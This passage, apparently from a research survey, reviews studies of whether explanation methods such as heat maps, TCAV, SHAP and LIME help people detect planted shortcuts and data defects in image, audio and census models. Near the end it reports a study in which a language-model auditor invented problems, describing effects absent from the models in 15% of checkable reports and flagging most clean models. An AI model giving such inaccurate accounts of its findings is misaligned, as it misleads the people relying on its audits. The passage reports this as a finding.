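| Method | Tag: K-SSD | Tag: FAM-GT | Tag: CCM | Blur: K-SSD |
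|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it to a considerable degree when the model did not. On the dog pictures, the clean model's gradient maps resembled the ideal tag map slightly more than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). A bright tag in a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag, but in most cases it was also the most prone to false alarms.

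Calculating a false-alarm rate from these scores would require choosing a threshold and counting how many clean models fall on the wrong side of it. A score of 0.56 therefore does not mean that 56% of clean models would raise an alarm.

The blur was much harder to find. Across the three sets of pictures, the methods scored 0.13 to 0.35 for a known blur and 0.47 to 0.88 for a known tag. But the paper's appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Adebayo and colleagues note that another group had also found attribution methods ineffective for cues that are hard to see.

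They also conclude that heat maps give no warning if the user sees only pictures without the cue. The CCM scores fit this conclusion poorly. By the paper's definition, a high score means no warning, but three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays, so the faulty and clean models' maps differed quite a lot. Users still might not notice, because they normally have no clean model to compare against and would not know what the difference meant. Two clean models trained with different seeds might also differ as much, and CCM has no baseline for that.

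The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept the user defines with example pictures. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both and raised no false alarms on clean models. It failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the results for faulty and clean models were statistically indistinguishable. An automatic method that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of pictures and did not work for stripes or blur.

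Influence functions rank the training examples by their effect on one prediction. If a user asks about a picture with a tag, more tagged training pictures appear near the top of the list, but the user has to choose a tagged picture to see this. One common quality check measures the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the same class as the test picture. This check improved in faulty models because a cue that appears in only one class raises this share.

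In an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, the researchers told only some participants that there might be spurious cues. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study, and a control group saw only the predictions.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
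|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people with no prior knowledge of the cue, which is true if success means rejecting the model. However, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 among people who had not been told about the cues, while people with no explanation rated both models 4. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not show them what was wrong.

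### Differences that a computer can detect

A person may miss a difference that is present in the explanations, so Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, used a classifier instead of a person to look for it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean image models. They trained the classifier to tell faulty models from clean ones using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it found no useful information.

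The idea comes from information theory. For a perfectly trained classifier,

average loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits. It is 0 if faulty and clean models produce the same range of explanations and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of this ideal, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

They planted a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture in two sets of simple computer-generated shapes.

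| Explanation | Flat shapes: square, stripe, noise | 3D shapes: square, stripe, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.80, 0.83, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| Influential training examples | 0.89, 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.87, 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72, 0.71, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.72, 0.57 |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier recognized faulty models almost perfectly, even from heat maps of pictures that had no cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

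If accuracy is 0.80 and error rates are equal for faulty and clean models, the rates match those in the earlier example, where only 31% of odd explanations came from a real defect. If accuracy were 0.99, 92% of odd explanations would come from a real defect.

These results do not give an auditor a usable detector. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and clean, and all the faulty ones had the same cue. An auditor who has one model and does not know what is wrong with it has no comparable set of labelled models to train a classifier on.

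Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the measures used in the 2022 study. In their toy problem, a perfect heat map scored 1.000 on K-SSD, and one made of random noise scored 0.965. The problem is not always this severe, since Adebayo and colleagues found that unrelated natural pictures scored below 0.005. Still, an SSIM score is hard to interpret without a random baseline for the same kind of picture.

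### Explanations fitted to noise

Researchers can also plant the defect in the features used to explain a prediction instead of the data used to make it. The linear model that LIME fits around an example often uses more readable features than the original model. For instance, a network might take the full text of a film review as input, while the explanation uses only a list of the words in it.

In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) added random noise to the readable features for handwritten digits and film reviews. The original network never used those features, so its accuracy stayed the same. LIME still reproduced the network's decisions almost perfectly, both when the features were essentially pure noise and when the researchers kept only a random selection of them. In their shorter paper on the same experiment, *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*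 (2017), they warn that a perfectly valid model could end up with absurd explanations.

A good fit to noise is possible because a linear model with many features is very flexible. If it has p columns of pure noise, n examples and no penalty on its weights, it explains on average this share of the variance in any outcome:

p / (n − 1)

The reduced digit pictures have 400 pixels, which gives 400 columns. With 501 examples the share is 80%, and with 401 it is 100%. LIME's constant term alone can also match the network's outputs closely if they are nearly the same for all the examples near the one being explained.

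A high fit score therefore does not show that an explanation is meaningful. An analyst who trusted the score might look for problems in sound training data to explain weights that came from noise.

The alternative that Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose is a network that must predict through its explanation. One part of the network reads the full input and produces the weights of a linear model. The network then applies these weights to the readable features to make its prediction:

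prediction = weights chosen for this input × readable features

When the researchers added noise to the readable features, this network became less accurate. Held-out accuracy therefore tests the features used in the explanations, which it does not do with LIME. With good features, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one. On the digits, its error was 0.73% to 0.76%, compared with 0.75%.

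The part of the model that chooses the weights sees the full input, so it could work out the answer and encode it in the weights, leaving the readable features with almost no effect on the prediction. To check for this, the researchers measured how much uncertainty about the answer remains once the choice of weights is known. In a model that predicted poverty in Uganda from satellite pictures and survey answers, the network mostly chose between two sets of weights, roughly one for towns and one for the countryside. The remaining uncertainty was about 77% for one set and 72% for the other, where 0% would mean that the choice alone determines the answer. The survey answers therefore contributed substantially to the predictions.

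### Coughs in happy recordings

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in recordings of emotional speech. They added a cough at a random moment to every recording labelled "happy" and to no others. The AUC for recognizing happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so a developer who looked only at the score would have thought the model had improved.

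To explain a prediction, the researchers divided the recording into tenth-of-a-second segments and made about 3,000 versions with different combinations of segments silenced, usually 20% to 40% of the recording. They ran the model on these versions, then trained a random forest to predict the model's output from which segments were silenced. The forest's importance scores showed which segments mattered.

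These scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a segment with a cough scored higher than a segment without one about 92% of the time. In the recording shown in the paper, the cough was the most important part for the faulty model. The clean model relied mostly on the word "great", but the cough also had some importance for it, perhaps because its training data contained few coughs. The 0.92 applies only to the faulty model, so the test does not give a false-alarm rate.

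Bolaños and colleagues write that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who did not know about it. They did not test this with listeners, but it is plausible because anyone who plays the marked segment will hear a cough. The method also works only when the cue is confined to particular moments in the recording. In the Alzheimer's recordings, the cue was steady background noise, so silencing a few tenths of a second would not remove it.

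The wider benchmark, in which models had to detect words, drums, music and dogs, shows that a popular substitute for planted tests can be misleading. Researchers often judge an explanation by how much the model's output changes when they remove the parts of the input marked as important. On the drum recordings, SHAP ranked best by this measure but worst when the explanations were checked against the known positions of the drum hits.

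### Finding and correcting planted shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared methods for finding a model's fault and for correcting it. They used five sets of pictures: artificial squares, two tasks with celebrity faces, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. The follicle pictures had a natural shortcut, but in the other four sets the researchers selected or altered the pictures so that a cue nearly always matched the label.

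Each of these four had two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue was present in 98% of one class and 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, it was present in half of one class and 2% of the other. With only 800 training pictures, each group that broke the pattern had 8. The table shows ordinary validation accuracy, then accuracy averaged over all combinations of class and cue, before and after correction with the method that did best overall.

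| Task and cue | Version | Validation accuracy | Group average before | Group average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | Symmetric | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| | Asymmetric | 92.0% | 68.1% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, strength of a watermark | Symmetric | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| | Asymmetric | 77.5% | 59.4% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | Symmetric | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
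| | Asymmetric | 89.0% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancer, color of the hospital's images | Symmetric | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| | Asymmetric | 88.5% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage, size | Natural | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% |

The cancer model had 99% validation accuracy but was barely better than guessing once hospital and diagnosis no longer matched. A model that used only the cue would score 98% on the symmetric validation data and 50% on balanced data.

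Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) was the best method, with the highest group average in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two. It alters a picture just enough to change the model's decision, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. For example, if a stronger watermark makes the model classify a person as smiling, the teacher answers that the person is still not smiling, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. CFKD did not help with the asymmetric cancer data, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

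The comparison may favor CFKD because Bender is one of the method's developers. It may also do so because one competing method, which retrains only the network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group, had to reuse pictures that the network had mostly memorized.

CFKD is also the only method in the comparison that does not require someone to label each picture for the cue. However, it needs a teacher that does not rely on the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used a second model trained on balanced data, which they could balance only because they knew the cue. A human expert could be the teacher instead without knowing the cue in advance, since the expert only has to judge whether the person is smiling. But the expert would have to judge thousands of altered pictures, because the researchers generated four for every original.

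The other methods need cue labels, so the researchers tried to get them with SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into groups. The labels were good enough to use in only five of the nine cases. (The paper's text and tables disagree about which version of the smiling task was among the five.) The labels were accurate for the squares, but SpRAy failed completely for gender. In one smiling task, SpRAy put 30 pictures in a group that should have had 10, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there.

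Even the five successes required prior knowledge of the cue. Automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reached the same result. With these labels, one correction method lowered the follicle model's accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

SpRAy also found features that nobody had planted. It grouped the tissue sample images by a black bar that covered part of some of them, and the images in the hair task by background color. Both groupings count as failures in a planted test because they hid the intended cue, but the black bar would be a useful discovery for someone auditing the data.

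Choosing the best settings for any of the methods was also unreliable, because the validation data had only two pictures in each group that broke the pattern. Classifying one more picture correctly in one of these groups raised that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

### From planted problems to unknown ones

A planted test usually makes detection easier than it would be in practice. The researchers know which pictures contain the cue and explain those. An auditor has to come across one. If a share q of pictures contains the cue and the auditor looks at n heat maps chosen at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

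1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

About a fifth of the horse pictures in the PASCAL collection had the photographer's tag, so heat maps for ten randomly chosen horse pictures would have an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If a cue appeared in 1% of pictures, the chance would be 10% with ten maps and 63% with a hundred.

The auditor must also realize that the cue is irrelevant. Anyone can see without medical training that a hospital tag does not indicate a child's bone age. It is much easier to accept gender as a real pattern in a model of hair color, or a pause as a real pattern in the speech of someone with suspected dementia. The tag on the horse images shows that people can discover a visible cue they did not suspect, but that tag was unusually obvious and still went unnoticed for years.

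Failure on a planted problem is more informative than success. If a method cannot reveal a blurred background to the researchers who planted it, an auditor has little reason to expect it to reveal an unknown one. A method that reveals a tag or a cough may also reveal other cues, provided they are as distinct and frequent.

The results also apply mainly to shortcuts in images and audio. Duplicate columns and badly filled-in missing values leave different signs, such as unstable feature rankings or a spike in a risk curve. A method's score on watermark tests is a poor guide to how well it reveals these defects. Researchers have planted such defects in census data, mainly to learn whether people would notice them.

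## Studies of whether people notice data problems in explanations

Readers can miss badly filled-in missing values or a duplicated column even when an explanation shows clear signs of the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their work. They then built those problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven people who worked with machine learning explored the data and the model and answered questions about them.

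Six participants used an Explainable Boosting Machine and its curves, and the other five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The two models had test accuracies of 0.907 and 0.904, so neither score looked alarming. The paper gives no score for the unaltered data, so it is unclear whether the defects changed accuracy.

| Problem | Subject of the question | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
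| Ages of 10% of high earners replaced with the mean, 38 | Age and income | 4 of 11 |
| "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." as separate categories | Type of employer and income | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | Each column and income | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours cut into arbitrary bins | Hours and income | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work today | 10 of 11 |
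| Only 20 misclassified people to learn from | How to improve accuracy | 8 of 11 |

The first four rows are defects in the data. Each participant noticed an average of one of the four, for a total of 11 out of a possible 44. The last two rows have much higher counts, but an experienced person could answer those questions without studying a plot.

Kaur and colleagues scored generously, giving credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Their questions also pointed to the affected feature, age, which analysts would not be told to look at in ordinary work. But the sample was very small, with eleven people from one company, and four out of eleven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%.

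### Explaining the spike away

The filled ages should have been easy to notice, because only high earners received the false value of 38. Suppose a quarter of all people are high earners, and 2.5% of all people are really 38, a third of them high earners. Changing the age of 10% of the other high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 33% to about 66%. Both kinds of plot showed this as a spike at age 38, whereas the problem in the hospital records appeared as a dip.

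Some participants saw the spike and accepted it. One who used the additive model said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and reported the highest possible confidence. The test could not have exposed the problem, because it used the same false ages as the model. Counting the people who were exactly 38 would have been more useful.

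Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular. Two largely gave up on the tools, one after failing to understand how SHAP calculates its values.

### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then ran a preregistered survey of 197 people with some machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

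People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicion, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds favored deploying the model, 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% gave it a low rating for deployment. One person with four years of experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts. Another, who had the real charts, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit.

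Many participants could not read the charts. For any given chart, at most 5.6% accurately described what the score on an axis meant, and about half misunderstood it completely. Compared with participants who used SHAP, those who used additive models read the charts more accurately, found the work less demanding, and were more doubtful about the model when the charts were scrambled.

Experienced people were only slightly more skeptical. Kaur and colleagues describe correlations of −0.17 and −0.27 between experience and confidence as strong, but experience accounts for only 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence.

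The survey is good evidence that people can accept a nonsensical explanation, but weaker evidence that explanations *cause* too much trust, because every participant saw an explanation. A group shown only the accuracy score might have been just as willing to deploy the model. Participants also worked from fixed pictures and could not explore the data themselves.

### Whether the evidence is there and whether people use it

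A reader can miss a defect because they overlooked the evidence or because the explanation contained none. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) distinguished these causes in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They drew many samples from the census data, planted the filled-age defect in some of them, and trained a model on each. They then trained a neural network to identify from the explanations which models came from defective data. If the network succeeds, the explanations contain evidence of the defect.

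Eighty online workers did the same task, 20 for each kind of explanation. They judged 15 models for practice, learning the correct answers after every five, and then 15 more without feedback. In the table, the number of examples is the number of people in the census data that the network or worker saw explanations for with each model.

| Information shown | Network, 1 example | Network, 10 | Network, 100 | Network, 1,000 | Workers, 1,000 |
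|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 58% | 57% | 58% | 67% | 41% |

A single explanation contains little evidence of a spike at age 38, because the spike is visible only in comparison with other ages. A hundred SHAP or additive explanations contain nearly all the evidence the network needs. LIME does much worse, probably because its local fit blends the spike with the ages around it. An analyst who relied on LIME could therefore miss the defect even after reading every chart carefully.

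With SHAP and additive models, people were the weak point. If half of the models were defective, guessing would score 50%, and the workers achieved about a third of the possible improvement:

(67.4 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 35% with SHAP

(64.4 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 29% with the additive model

The SHAP workers' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 12 points on a 15-question test, so some workers evidently learned what to look for and others did not. Workers given only predictions scored below 50%, which suggests they had picked up a wrong rule. All workers saw plots of 1,000 examples, so the study does not show how many examples a person needs.

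The strength of the defect also matters. Chen, Johnson and colleagues matched the age plots in *Interpreting Interpretability* much more closely by filling 30% of the high earners' ages than by filling the stated 10%. When they filled 10%, their network averaged 82% accuracy with SHAP and 75% with the additive model, and results varied greatly between runs. It made no errors when they filled 20% or more. The perfect scores in the table are therefore consistent with a strong defect, and a weaker one might leave even a careful reader unsure.

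Only the network was tested on the two education columns. Its accuracy with SHAP rose from 75% when the columns matched in 10% of rows to 99.7% when they matched in 90%. Its accuracy with the additive model was erratic and never averaged more than 84%. SHAP's output therefore contained evidence of the redundancy that most of the eleven data scientists missed, although a network trained on labelled cases may use patterns that no person would recognize.

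An explanation method can be the best for one question and the worst for another. When asked whether increasing a feature would increase the model's output, workers scored 69% with LIME and 41% with SHAP. The wording of the instructions also misled people in pilot tests. When told that a positive score meant that a measurement contributed to a high price, many concluded that a larger measurement would raise the price, which does not follow.

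When labels are wrong, explanations may give people no useful information beyond the model's predictions. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed test relied on predictions. Chen, Johnson and colleagues simulated that test with a network, which detected the problem more than 95% of the time from predictions and 50% to 65% of the time from heat maps.

As in other planted tests, the workers knew that a defect might be present, and they had also practiced on the same one repeatedly.

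### Ready-made explanations and effort

People might notice more data problems if they had to work harder for an explanation. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment on the same census task, again with filled ages and two education columns. They assigned each of 119 practitioners to one of five setups. The two interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, let users filter the data and edit a person's features to see how the prediction changes.

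| Setup | People | Minutes | Reported effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Additive model plots | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with the tools took about a fifth as long and were, in the paper's words, "17% less accurate", meaning 17 percentage points (about 42% rather than 59%). On a five-question test, that is slightly less than one correct answer.

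The control group could also get explanations by writing code to produce them, and the hints supplied some of that code. For one question, the hint included the picture that the other groups saw from the start. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones that people had to obtain themselves. The control group wrote code and read documentation far more often, which must account for some of the extra time it took.

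Kaur and colleagues explain the results by *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Readers get a quick impression from a clear chart and stop there. The researchers had expected interactive tools to prevent this by encouraging exploration, but users found the tools burdensome and guessed instead. Experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to settle. People who answered more accurately tended to be less confident and more inclined to think the data contained errors.

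The answer options make this account difficult to test. Each question had two correct options, two tempting but wrong ones, and one that was plainly wrong. Someone choosing at random would get 40% right, and all four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. These groups chose "plausible" answers 55% to 65% of the time. Kaur and colleagues take this high rate as a sign that people were settling for good enough, but random choice would produce 60%, because three of the five options counted as plausible.

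Only the group with additive plots clearly differed from random choice, picking the plainly wrong option 10% of the time rather than the 20% expected by chance. In the other groups, reading the charts hurriedly and clicking with hardly any reading would produce similar results. The lower reported effort with static plots fits the authors' account, as does *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), whose researchers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail but found that they did not.

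Dropouts could also have contributed. Kaur and colleagues added hints to the control setup because they feared that people would abandon it. If the least motivated participants quit anyway, those who remained would have been unusually diligent.

The 17 points come from questions about which feature to remove, which ages were most likely to have high incomes, and why the model had made certain predictions, so they do not measure how many data problems people missed. A false spike or a duplicate column could mislead someone on the first two questions. Participants addressed the defects directly only when they rated how confident they were that the data had none.

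### Correct advice with a misleading explanation

A data problem that does not lower accuracy can leave people with a correct prediction and a bad reason for it. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) studied that combination in *Explanations considered harmful*, though with logic puzzles instead of a trained model. They gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, along with a simulated chatbot that offered an answer and an explanation for each puzzle. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly, with sound explanations for seven and misleading ones for six.

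In one puzzle, the student had to find the odd word out. The chatbot correctly chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were colors, when they were all names of flowers.

Students were significantly less accurate when a correct answer came with a misleading explanation rather than a sound one. A randomly chosen student's score with sound explanations was higher than a randomly chosen score with misleading ones about 79% of the time. Confidence did not differ significantly, and Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students did not notice that the explanations were misleading.

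That inference does not fit the design well. The advice was correct, so a student who believed the explanation and followed the advice would have answered correctly. Lower accuracy means that more students rejected correct advice, most likely because the explanation looked wrong to them. The lack of a significant difference in confidence is weak evidence in a sample of 22.

The two kinds of explanation also came with different puzzles, which may have affected the result. The paper reports that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would make the harm larger than it appears. It found more harm among weaker students, but it identified them by their accuracy in the same experiment, so that comparison is partly circular.

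*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar harm in a task closer to machine learning. Online participants studied an image classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. Uninformative explanations made their predictions less accurate, which the paper interprets to mean that a wrong explanation is worse than none. A defect that affects only the explanation can therefore still lead someone who must act on a model's output to make wrong decisions.

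### Training, interfaces and AI assistants

Showing people the data along with the model can help them. In *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts adjusted a prediction model's training data using different dashboards. Those who saw explanations of both the data and the model did best, and 88.8% of them improved the model's accuracy. The experts found that a ranking of features was not enough to act on and trusted their medical knowledge instead. Displays of data quality and value distributions encouraged them to explore the records. But the study measured success by accuracy, which poorly reflects whether people found defects that accuracy does not reveal.

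Practice with feedback may also help people notice data problems. In the filled-age test, workers with SHAP scored 61% during practice and 67% afterwards, and those with additive plots went from 58% to 64%. These gains were modest and involved one defect, and nobody tested whether they carried over to others. In the evaluation of *LeakageDetector* (2025), a programming tool that searches code for leakage, eight volunteers began with an hour's tutorial. The evaluation had no untrained group for comparison, and the tool inspects code rather than explanations.

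In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people SHAP plots, heat maps and other explanations, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain was largest for those who had seen the fewest such charts. Truss and colleagues did not measure whether anyone noticed a fault. People readily explained away the spike at 38, so fluent text that makes a chart seem sensible could do harm when the data are defective.

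An AI system can also search for flaws itself. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 models trained on records of stroke patients. They added one flaw to the output of each of 24 models, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients, and left the other eight unaltered. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, almost always listing it first.

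Of the auditor's 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. If one model in ten is flawed, a report of any problem from this auditor raises the chance that a model is flawed only from 10% to about 11%. The first problem it lists is more useful, but in 11 of the 24 audits of clean models, that problem was something the model did not do.

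The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three types. A script written to look for those types found all 24. The test had no human readers and no defective data, so it did not show whether a person could pick out the serious problem when the list for even a clean model averaged 17 problems.

Language models may find leakage more easily when a published method shows signs of it. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested recognized that a gesture-recognition study with nearly perfect results had probably used the same people for training and testing. The test covered only this one known case and included no sound studies for comparison.

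People who use assistants to find data problems will have to judge the assistants' reports as well as the charts. *The Data Hospital* (2026), a design for an assistant that finds and repairs such problems, proposes to test how well users do this by giving them some deliberately incorrect suggestions and recording which ones they accept.
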